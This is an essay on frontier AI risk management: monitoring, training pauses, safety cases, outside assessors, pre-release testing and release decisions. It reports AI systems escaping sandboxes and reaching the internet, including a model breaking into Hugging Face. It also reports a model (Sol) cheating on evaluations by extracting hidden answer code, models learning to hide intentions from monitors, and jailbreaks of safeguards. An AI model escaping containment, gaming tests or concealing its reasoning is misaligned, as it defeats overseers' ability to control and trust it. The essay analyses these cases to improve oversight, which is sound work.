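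Before the incident, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. It wasn't monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. In effect, OpenAI had decided whether to monitor the model based on a forecast of its capabilities.

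OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools if the model is at least as capable as Sol, the line below Astra. If the monitoring system raises its most serious kind of alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity as a precaution.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored (inference means running a model, as opposed to adjusting its weights). The overhead varies considerably between tasks. At 20%, if monitored work takes up 300 of a company's 1,000 units of compute, monitoring adds 60 units, or 6% of the total. Constantin's description of the overhead as "a fifth of the machine" would be right only if OpenAI monitored everything it ran.

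### Rewriting the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI announced on the same day that it would revise its Preparedness Framework to combine the safeguards for training and deployment. According to Constantin, most of the framework dated from December 2023. The version then in force required safeguards during development only for models that reached "Critical".

That rule is difficult to apply in time. To learn whether a model is "Critical" in cybersecurity, a developer has to let it attempt difficult attacks with good tools, which is one of the riskiest uses of an unreleased model. If the developer adds the strongest safeguards only after seeing the result, the test runs without them. The August monitoring rule partly fixes this by starting at Sol's level of capability.

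OpenAI gave no date for the new framework. It had already changed its practice and planned to rewrite the policy later. That order is reasonable after an incident, but it leaves outsiders unsure which rules apply in the meantime.

### The September pause and the safety-case guidelines

The August changes didn't prevent another failure on 20 September, when a model in training gained limited internet access it wasn't supposed to have. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. The company also said it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards.

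At the end of September, OpenAI published initial guidelines for safety cases covering frontier training. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that the system doesn't pose unacceptable risk, so somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains that the guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. For alignment, developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating on its tasks. They should clean the training data and have both people and AI agents check it. They should also track how often the model recognises that it is being tested, because this makes the results less reliable, and set a rate of recognition that blocks further progress.

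The guidelines also advise against showing a model's step-by-step reasoning to the automated graders that score its work. If a grader penalised bad intentions in the reasoning, the model might learn to stop writing them down while still acting on them. Monitors that read the reasoning would then have less evidence of those intentions.

OpenAI recommends using versions of the model in training to look for weaknesses in the sandboxes, or isolated environments, meant to contain it. These attempts need their own safety analysis. It also recommends a live monitoring system that catches as much misbehaviour as possible, alerts a person on call and automatically pauses the run before harm occurs. Developers should keep records that nobody can alter, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

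A developer could use this evidence to argue that three failures are unlikely to happen together. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that training produces a model that tries to escape, a 2% chance that the sandbox fails to contain it, and a 10% chance that monitoring fails to stop it in time. If these failures are independent, the chance of all three is 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000.

But a model that is much more capable than expected could defeat several protections at once. If one run in a hundred produces such a model, and each of the three parts then has a 50% chance of failing, the overall risk rises to about 1 in 700. That is seven times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the unexpected model. A safety case for training therefore depends heavily on the capability forecast, which OpenAI got wrong in July.

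The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so they don't cover pretraining or deployment. A company could follow them fully and still leave a pretrained model's weights poorly protected for months. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi doubts whether the guidelines would be enough but thinks full implementation would put the company "miles ahead" of current practice.

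### OpenAI's three stages

On 18 November, OpenAI described a wider process in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The process divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. At each stage, OpenAI considers whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and access.

During research, OpenAI trains and tests the model in sandboxes without live internet access. It relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it can't yet count on the model to behave well. Its evidence at this stage includes alignment tests and attempts by teams of its strongest models to reach the internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from.

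OpenAI also measures monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Suppose two models each cheat on 1% of tasks. The first usually writes down its plan to cheat, and monitors catch 90% of its cheating. The second leaves the plan out, and monitors catch only 50%. A test that only counted cheating would give both models the same score, but over 10,000 tasks the first would cheat undetected 10 times and the second 50 times.

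In the second stage, employees use the model for practical work. The sandbox offers less protection once the model can access the internet and company systems, so OpenAI relies more on alignment, limits built into the surrounding software, and live monitoring. The main dangers are that the model could bypass security restrictions, leak data, or send sensitive information to the wrong place. OpenAI monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools.

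The company has also built a central way to stop research work. It can cut off a model's further output within 35 seconds of staff giving the instruction, even if the research team has not built its own stopping mechanism. But under the August rules, the alert could take 30 minutes and the decision another 30, so a model could act for about an hour after the system first detected a problem. An automatic pause could halve that time, whereas a faster shutdown would barely reduce it.

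OpenAI's staff judge whether a model is ready to advance. The company says that its Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff from different departments, may review these decisions, and that the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Under the April 2025 framework, the advisory group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject them. Outsiders can't tell from the word "may" which decisions reach the group or the committee, or what happens if either disagrees with the people running the project.

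### Anthropic's pretraining delay

Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the quality of the model's alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

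A delay before pretraining, unlike a launch delay, gives the company up to six more weeks to prepare every safeguard, including weight protection and internal monitoring. Six weeks is only about a third of the four months the hypothetical classifier would take.

Anthropic is also reassigning staff. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it had already moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. This does not include the roughly 150 product engineers who began moving to security work in April (Fortune, 2026). People need time to learn a new system, so those who move in December may contribute little by January.

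Anthropic has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were or how many remain. The company is also checking the safety and monitorability of major new training methods before it adopts them. These checks could keep it from adopting a method that makes a model more capable but its reasoning harder to follow. Such a choice would be expensive to reverse after a large training run had used the method.

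Anthropic delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and limited staff use while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). It separately paused general releases because of the quality of its misuse classifiers.

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports Amodei's acknowledgement that smaller-scale research continues during the pretraining delay and will offset some of it, though by no means all of it. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, six weeks of research makes them about 14% more efficient, so the January run would have about 14% more effective compute than the same run in November. If effective compute normally grows 15x a year, the company would recover about 17 of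 the 42 days of progress lost to the delay. Using more computing power in January would recover more.

Anthropic may also have given up less through the delay than it seems. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asks whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later training anyway. That is plausible, since three of its models had finished training between July and October. Another reader replies that an employee would probably speak out if the pause were fake. The staff transfers are better evidence that Anthropic gave something up, because engineers who move to security can't also work on the next model.

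### The 14-day wait

Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to develop future models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. CyberScoop describes this as an experiment. Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait, and he recommends 60 to 90 days for the industry.

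Under this wording, Anthropic can still use the new model for other work, such as finding security flaws or testing safeguards. It can also continue capability research with older models, or immediately use a new model that doesn't advance the frontier. These exemptions make the rule easier to follow, but Anthropic has to decide whether a model advances the frontier and whether a project counts as capability research. For example, a better method for training a model to follow instructions could serve both safety and capability.

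Waiting would probably have little effect on Anthropic's pace. Suppose its current model doubles the speed of research and a new one would raise that to 2.2 times normal. During a 14-day wait, the company does 28 days' worth of ordinary research instead of 30.8. It then needs a little over a day at the faster speed to catch up. A 60-day wait would set it back by about five days, and a 90-day wait by about eight.

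Waiting to use a new model slows the company more when the model is unusually good at AI research. If the model would raise research speed from two to four times normal, waiting 14 days to use it would set the company back by a week. This is useful because a sudden jump in ability is when staff most need time to examine a model before relying on its work.

Two weeks is enough time to run automated tests and look for signs that a model sabotages its tasks, but not to run a long laboratory study or build a new classifier. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 to 4.8 an average of 62 days apart. At that pace, a wait of 60 to 90 days would leave researchers using the previous model for nearly the whole interval, which would slow the development cycle much more reliably than a two-week wait.

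### Reacting to an incident and planning a delay

OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay affected different kinds of work, so their lengths aren't a direct measure of how cautious each company was.

| Company and date | Work affected | Length | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, by August 2026 | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra |
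| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | A model in training reached the internet |
| Anthropic, November 2026 to January 2027 | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | A higher standard of security and alignment |

An incident gives a developer specific evidence of what to repair. After July, OpenAI knew that it had relied too much on sandboxes and had left a dangerous model unmonitored. The drawback is that the failure has already happened, and in this case it harmed another company. OpenAI also had to interrupt many projects at once and examine each one before resuming it.

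A planned delay is less disruptive than an unplanned one because the company can use its staff and computers for something else. Suppose a computing cluster costs $5 million a day. An emergency that leaves it idle for 11 days wastes $55 million, while a planned 42-day delay wastes $21 million if the company finds other work for 90% of the cluster. These figures leave out the commercial cost of releasing the model later, which could be far larger. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

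The disadvantage of a planned delay is that the company doesn't have to fix any specific problem before it ends. When a delay follows an incident, outsiders can at least ask whether the company has dealt with the known cause. Anthropic has promised to meet a higher standard, but by January it could have finished some improvements and still be working on others. People who want to start the training run could then reasonably claim good progress.

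Anthropic also made its decision under some outside pressure. CyberScoop reports that models from several companies, including Anthropic, had escaped their test environments during the summer, although Amodei says that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. Anthropic acted before its next model existed, but it knew how earlier models had failed.

### Pass marks and outside assessors

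Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a specific threshold for starting a training run or moving a model into internal use. OpenAI asks whether protections are "sufficient", and Anthropic asks whether it is "satisfied". Anthropic's broadest security goal isn't due until July 2027, so its standard for pretraining in January is presumably lower than that goal.

A company could publish minimum conditions for starting a run. For example, it might promise to wait until its strongest existing model has failed to escape the new sandbox in a stated number of attempts, and until monitors have caught a stated share of planted misbehaviour. If the conditions weren't met, everyone would have a clear reason to delay the run. Meeting them wouldn't prove that the run was safe, because a model could pass a fixed set of tests and still fail in a new way, as OpenAI's long-running model did. For the same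 reason, a single score would be a poor substitute for judgement.

thezvi makes a more basic objection to Amodei's essay. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely, but thezvi finds no explanation of why he thinks it can, or how he would discover that he was wrong. A condition that relies on a company's confidence in itself is weakest when that confidence is mistaken.

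Outside assessors could help, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to use them. Anthropic has brought in METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three AI research organisations (Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire). Their first assessments concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

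Apollo, for example, will examine whether OpenAI's training rewarded models for secretly working against the company, whether demanding tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. These are among the questions a good safety case would need to answer. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

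Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow. She said only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and none can read OpenAI's Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that it expects to deepen these relationships and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't already approved. Talking to staff matters because assessors may not know which documents to request until someone mentions a problem.

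The assessors investigate and report, but OpenAI still decides whether to start or resume a training run. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at the company, which has been releasing a new main version about every nine weeks, so OpenAI may have trained and deployed one or two more models by the time the team finishes.

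## Testing just before release and updating afterwards

Testers who come in just before a release have one nearly finished model to examine and often only a few days to do it, whereas Apollo had four months.

Developers use the last weeks before release to run final capability tests, attack the safeguards, give outsiders access and write the safety report, known as a system card or model card. Much of this work has to happen in order. Red teams can't properly attack a classifier until engineers have finished it, and developers can't report results until the tests are done. If training overruns and the launch date stays the same, testers have less time.

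The Frontier Model Forum estimates that automated comparisons with older models take days. Checking whether a model removes a particular obstacle for an attacker, such as a lack of laboratory skill, takes a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first results are worrying. Simulating a whole attack takes so much work that the Forum suggests doing it periodically instead of for every model. Two weeks is therefore about enough to clear a harmless model, but a developer that finds something alarming in the second week will probably have to postpone the launch.

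### How long outside testers get

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. The newspaper's sources were eight people who were either OpenAI staff or outside testers, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some testers had less than a week with a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4.

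The tests had also become less thorough. OpenAI had promised specialised tests, which can involve fine-tuning a model on custom data, for misuse such as making biological weapons. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that the company had run these tests only on older, less capable models.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that no standard requires fine-tuning. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The efficiency claim is plausible for automated benchmarks, but automation doesn't help much when a biologist has to read the answers.

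*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists the testing periods that companies and testers have disclosed. An AI model did much of the research, and miclchen checked only some of the entries. The table shows part of the list.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Disclosed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
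| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The US government's testing centre also had a week to test Opus 4.6. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most such tests. METR's work on GPT-5 came closest to that length.

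These figures fluctuate rather than steadily decline. Outside testing took only about a week in late 2024, lengthened for o3 and GPT-5, and then became short again. The older figures of several months aren't quite comparable with the later ones, because OpenAI began recruiting experts for GPT-4 about seven months before release and gave GPT-4o's testers a series of unfinished versions over roughly ten weeks. The list also leaves out every model whose testing period nobody disclosed.

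A short testing period before release can prevent a formal assessment, as it did with Apollo's testing of Opus 4.6. Apollo received one version on 24 January and another on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time to develop.

### Testing the version that people will use

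The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI tested checkpoints, versions of a model saved before it is finished. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

Testing an earlier version of the model gives testers more time, but the finished model may behave differently. A developer can reduce this problem by running the slow tests on the earlier version and repeating the quick ones on the finished model. If the quick scores barely change, the slow results probably still apply. If they change a lot, the developer should repeat the slow tests, even if that delays the launch.

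Safeguards can also change late. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different requests, in six hours of expert work. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had addressed the problem and that its external red teams had confirmed the final version blocked every verified high-severity attack. But the institute could not properly test that version, so the public had to rely mainly on OpenAI's word about the new safeguards, because the good independent evidence was about the ones OpenAI had replaced.

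Even access to the finished model may not be enough. METR (2026) received the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version, and the model's unedited reasoning. It still could not measure the model's time horizon, because Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

METR estimated Sol's 50% horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Discarding those attempts gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a range from 13 hours to more than a year of continuous work. METR considered none of these estimates robust. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond other models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on scores that OpenAI supplied.

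METR found Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse misbehaviour. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might be more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. Tests just before release can't distinguish a well-behaved model from one that hides its misbehaviour well. METR says that telling them apart requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

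OpenAI also had to approve METR's account before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information.

### Safety reports after launch

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. On 2 April, a spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Google published a six-page model card about three weeks after the launch and a longer report in late June.

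In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter calling the delay a breach of trust. Google had promised at the Seoul summit to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, quotes Google's reply that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5. In that reply, Google didn't say whether the institute had tested the model before the launch.

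Part of the dispute was about what counts as a release. Google called the March version a "preview" and planned the detailed report for the final version. But anyone could use the preview, so the public was already exposed to any danger it posed. The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible, which seems the right definition for safety purposes.

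Other companies' safety reports were also late or brief. OpenAI published the system card for deep research weeks after launch, and published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider the model to be at the frontier. Critics found Meta's card for Llama 4 too short.

Google may well have finished its tests in March and taken until June to write them up, so the late report doesn't prove that the tests were late. But outsiders had no way to check this during those three months, when they could have objected to the release or taken precautions.

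### Estimating rare failures from a short test

Even a careful test covers far fewer requests than the public will make. Suppose a developer sends a model 1,000 dangerous requests and the model refuses them all. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (with 95% confidence). If the public later makes ten million such requests, that rate would produce about 30,000 failures.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to get more information from a small test. A model's answers vary, so a request that it refuses once may succeed on the thousandth attempt. For each request, the researchers estimate the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A request with a probability of 0.1% looks harmless in an ordinary test but is much more dangerous than one with a probability of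 0.0001%.

They then look at how the highest probabilities rise as the number of requests grows. They convert each probability *p* into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*),

which is higher for more dangerous requests. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, among the most dangerous requests, the scores follow a straight line:

ln(1/*n*) = *a*ψ + *b*.

Here ψ is the score that only one request in *n* reaches, and *a* and *b* are constants. The researchers estimate the constants from the ten highest scores in the test. If *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that corresponds to ψ, the line can be rewritten as

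−ln *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*),

with *k* = −1/*a* and *C* = e^(*b*/*a*). (The constant *a* is negative, so *k* is positive.) This resembles OpenAI's formula for GPT-4's programming scores, with the number of requests in place of training compute.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the top 1% have an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and the most dangerous request has one of 0.1%. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 9.2 and 6.9, so a tenfold increase in requests multiplies the figure by 0.75. If this pattern continues, the figure will be 5.2 for 10,000 requests, 3.9 for 100,000 and 2.9 for a million. The most dangerous request in a million would then succeed about 5% of the time, although none in the test succeeded more than 0.1% of the time.

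Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several Claude models. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, their predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across a wider set of test sizes and models, 72% of predictions were that close.

The 28% of forecasts outside the tenfold range must have missed by more than a thousandfold on average, because the average error across all settings was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold. Most of these errors concerned tiny probabilities, though, since the average error in absolute terms was below two percentage points. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, while a simpler statistical method did so 72% of the time.

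Most of these tests measured the chance that a model would write one exact dangerous sentence, because this was faster. Jones and colleagues ran a smaller, more realistic experiment in which they sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale word. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. Sampling takes a lot of computation, since 100 answers to each of 1,000 requests means 100,000 answers, though a developer can stop early on requests that look harmless.

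The method's main weakness is its assumption that the public's requests will resemble those in the test. Attackers study a model and change their approach, so the worst real request may be much worse than the forecast. The researchers also checked predictions only for deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test, while companies handle billions of requests. A safety team should therefore treat an alarming forecast as a good reason to delay release, but give less weight to a reassuring one.

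The forecast can also help a team decide how widely to release a model. In the worked example, the worst request in 100,000 would succeed about 2% of the time. If the company considered 2% acceptable but 5% too high, it could limit the first release to 100,000 requests of this kind and use real requests to improve the forecast before expanding.

### Claude Mythos Preview

A limited release gives a developer time to improve its safeguards while some people benefit from the model. Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026, because it considered the model too good at finding software flaws for general release, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #75*.

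Access to Mythos went mainly to organisations in the United States, along with the UK AI Security Institute. Security companies could use it to look for flaws before attackers had a comparable model. The Decoder reports that one of them, Palo Alto Networks, said three weeks of analysis with new AI models matched a year of manual attack testing and covered more ground. The company also used GPT-5.5-Cyber and Claude Opus 4.7, so it isn't clear how much of this was due to Mythos.

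A short list of users leaves out people with good reasons to want access. Transformer reported that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos while CISA, the agency responsible for civilian cyber defence, apparently had no access. Central banks and intelligence agencies in other countries worried that they were at a disadvantage. Restricting access also helps much less if the model is easy to steal, and Transformer cited a leak involving Mythos as evidence that Anthropic's security wasn't good enough to protect dangerous capabilities.

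On 9 June, about two months after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It described Fable's abilities as similar to those of Mythos Preview, but added strict safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, which made the wider release possible. It also made Mythos 5, a version without those safeguards.

Two months is only half the time needed to build the hypothetical classifier. Anthropic could probably work faster because it already had several generations of classifiers and staff who knew how to test them. A company starting from nothing would have needed a longer limited release.

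Defenders' head start was also shorter than those two months suggest. In April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public, and Transformer judged it only slightly worse than Mythos at carrying out a cyberattack. OpenAI relied on refusals for ordinary users and allowed riskier uses only for vetted users. From then on, defenders depended on OpenAI's safeguards as well as Anthropic's restrictions.

### Two decisions not to release

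OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026 after its researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that the company was weighing the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour.

A misuse classifier wouldn't have solved this, because it flags dangerous requests, and a model that oversteps its instructions can cause harm even when the request is innocent. Limiting access to vetted customers wouldn't help much either, because the problem is the model's behaviour, whoever is using it. Monitoring could stop some of the harm, but training a better model is more dependable.

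OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days later. A company that replaces its models every couple of months can skip a bad one at moderate cost, because customers soon get the next. The decision would be much harder for a company that released one model a year.

In November, Anthropic announced that it had paused general releases of new advanced models. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that it did so because its safeguards weren't strong enough to prevent misuse. According to Scripps News, Amodei said that setbacks in launching models, both internally and commercially, had caused "costly delays".

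Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 to everyone three weeks before this announcement, so either the pause was recent or it didn't cover every model. Outsiders can't tell how far the classifiers fell short or what result would end the pause. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic could still give vetted customers access while it improved the classifiers, because the models remain useful and the main danger comes from the people who might use them.

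Investors didn't seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). One morning's share price is weak evidence, especially since the announcement also covered the delay in training, and rumours of an encryption breakthrough at Anthropic had circulated over the weekend.

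### Repairing safeguards after release

OpenAI says developers need tests before release, monitoring, and the ability to "pause or roll back". People who try to break the safeguards provide some of the most useful information. OpenAI launched a bug bounty alongside GPT-5.5, offering rewards for universal jailbreaks that defeat the model's biology protections.

When someone reports a new attack, the developer can generate many variations of it, add them to the training examples and retrain the classifier. Engineers then check that the attack no longer works and that the new classifier doesn't block many more harmless requests. This can take far less than four months because the developer already has the training data, software and testers. An automated attacker like Anthropic's, which takes a day or two, could do much of the checking.

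How quickly the developer hears about an attack may matter more than how quickly it retrains. Suppose people use a new jailbreak 200 times a day, the developer learns about it after ten days, and retraining takes two more. The jailbreak will have been used 2,400 times. Retraining in one day instead of two would prevent 200 uses, while learning about the jailbreak after three days instead of ten would prevent 1,400. A bounty that persuades one person to report an attack early could therefore prevent more misuse than a faster training process.

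Developers also need to repeat old capability tests. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model may fail a test with today's tools and pass it with tools released later. Attackers can also combine models with different strengths, such as one that is good at producing ideas and another that is good at practical details, so testing each model alone could miss what they can do together. A major new tool or a new model from another company is therefore a good reason to test again, even if the developer's own model hasn't changed.

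### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

If a repair takes too long, a developer can withdraw the model. Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026, when the US government ordered it to restrict the model days after release.

The government said Fable could return once Anthropic fixed a jailbreak. *AI #173*, a newsletter published a week into the suspension, argues that this was impossible because a model that is good at writing secure code has to understand how attacks work, so no filter can cleanly separate the two skills. It says Anthropic could either stop trying to block requests about attacks or take away much of Fable's ability to write code.

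That may overstate the difficulty, since a filter can be useful without being perfect. But the objection does point to a real problem with the government's condition. Anthropic could show that it had fixed one particular jailbreak, but it couldn't show that no similar one existed. If the government wanted proof that none existed, the suspension might never end. A better condition would state how much expert effort the safeguards have to withstand.

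About two weeks after the suspension, the government allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Mythos 5 lacked Fable's strict safeguards, so the government relied on knowing who the users were. The same day, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, which it had limited to about 20 government-approved organisations at the government's request. OpenAI described the restriction as temporary and said it didn't want such control to become normal.

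Suspending a model stops further misuse through the developer's servers, but also takes the model away from everyone using it properly, including defenders. A developer can reduce the disruption by keeping an older model available and making it easy for customers to switch back.

### Published weights

These measures depend on the developer controlling the computers that run the model. Once the developer publishes the weights, copies run without its classifier or monitoring. A bug bounty may still find a weakness, but the developer can't make people install the repaired version, and attackers have a strong reason to keep the old one. Suspending the developer's own service doesn't affect the copies.

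A limited release doesn't work reliably either, because a single recipient can pass the model file on. The developer also can't limit the number of attempts. If a request has a 0.1% chance of producing dangerous instructions, someone who tries it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of success, and 3,000 attempts raise that to 95%. A company that runs the model itself might notice thousands of identical requests and block the account, but a developer can't see requests made on an attacker's own computer.

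Narayanan and Kapoor's point that downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones applies to Mythos Preview. In April 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek said its downloadable V4 model was three to six months behind the leading models. If that estimate holds for cyberattacks, anyone would be able to download a model of similar ability to Mythos Preview some time between July and October, and defenders had until then to use their early access.

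A developer that intends to publish a model's weights could first offer the model through its own servers for a few months and watch how people misuse it. It could then decide against publishing, or remove some dangerous knowledge through further training. But it would still have to test the model after fine-tuning, with no safeguards outside the model and with the best tools available, and leave a large safety margin for tools that don't exist yet.

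## Competition, legal deadlines and proposed common limits

A developer that withholds a model or waits for a better safeguard usually does so while its competitors carry on, and this competitive pressure can lead it to abandon a cautious schedule. Laws and agreements between companies could reduce the pressure by making every developer wait.

### How a rival changes the cost of delay

In the worked comparison of building a classifier early or late, each month of delay cost the company 2 units. A danger found two weeks before launch caused a 3.5-month delay, which cost 7 units. If a rival releases a model of similar ability, customers have somewhere else to go, and each month of delay might cost 4 units instead. The same 3.5-month delay would then cost 14.

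If the company is certain to keep its promise not to launch without the classifier, it has a reason to start work sooner. With a perfect test and no burden on users, preparing becomes better than waiting once the chance of danger passes about 3%, instead of 6%, and building at once becomes best above 15%, instead of 26%.

But the rival's release also makes the promise harder to keep. Launching without the classifier caused harm of 50 when nobody else offered the capability. If attackers can already get the same help from the rival's model, the company's launch might add only a fifth of that harm, or 10. That is less than the loss of 14 from delaying, so the company now has a reason to launch, even if it would have waited had the rival not released its model.

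The argument is weaker than it looks because much of the 14 is business that moves to the rival, which is a loss for the company but not for the public. Customers also suffer less from a delay when they can use another model. A rival's release can therefore increase the company's loss from a delay while reducing the harm to everyone else. The estimate of a fifth is also a guess that favors the company. If the rival repairs its model, attackers can still use the company's unprotected one.

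Companies have little time to spare. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google rolled out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, less time than Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay. It also cites Amodei's estimate that US developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

### Clauses about competitors

Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and establish that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

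OpenAI reasons that a safeguard prevents less harm when attackers can get the same help elsewhere. The public acknowledgement is the most useful of the four conditions because it is the only one outsiders can easily check. OpenAI itself judges whether the rival's safeguards are comparable, though it may know little about them, and how much risk its own change adds.

The clause could also lower standards across the industry. If one company releases a model with almost no protection and its competitors promise only to do better than that, their protections could all fall to just above that level. Each competitor could truthfully claim that its own change had made little difference.

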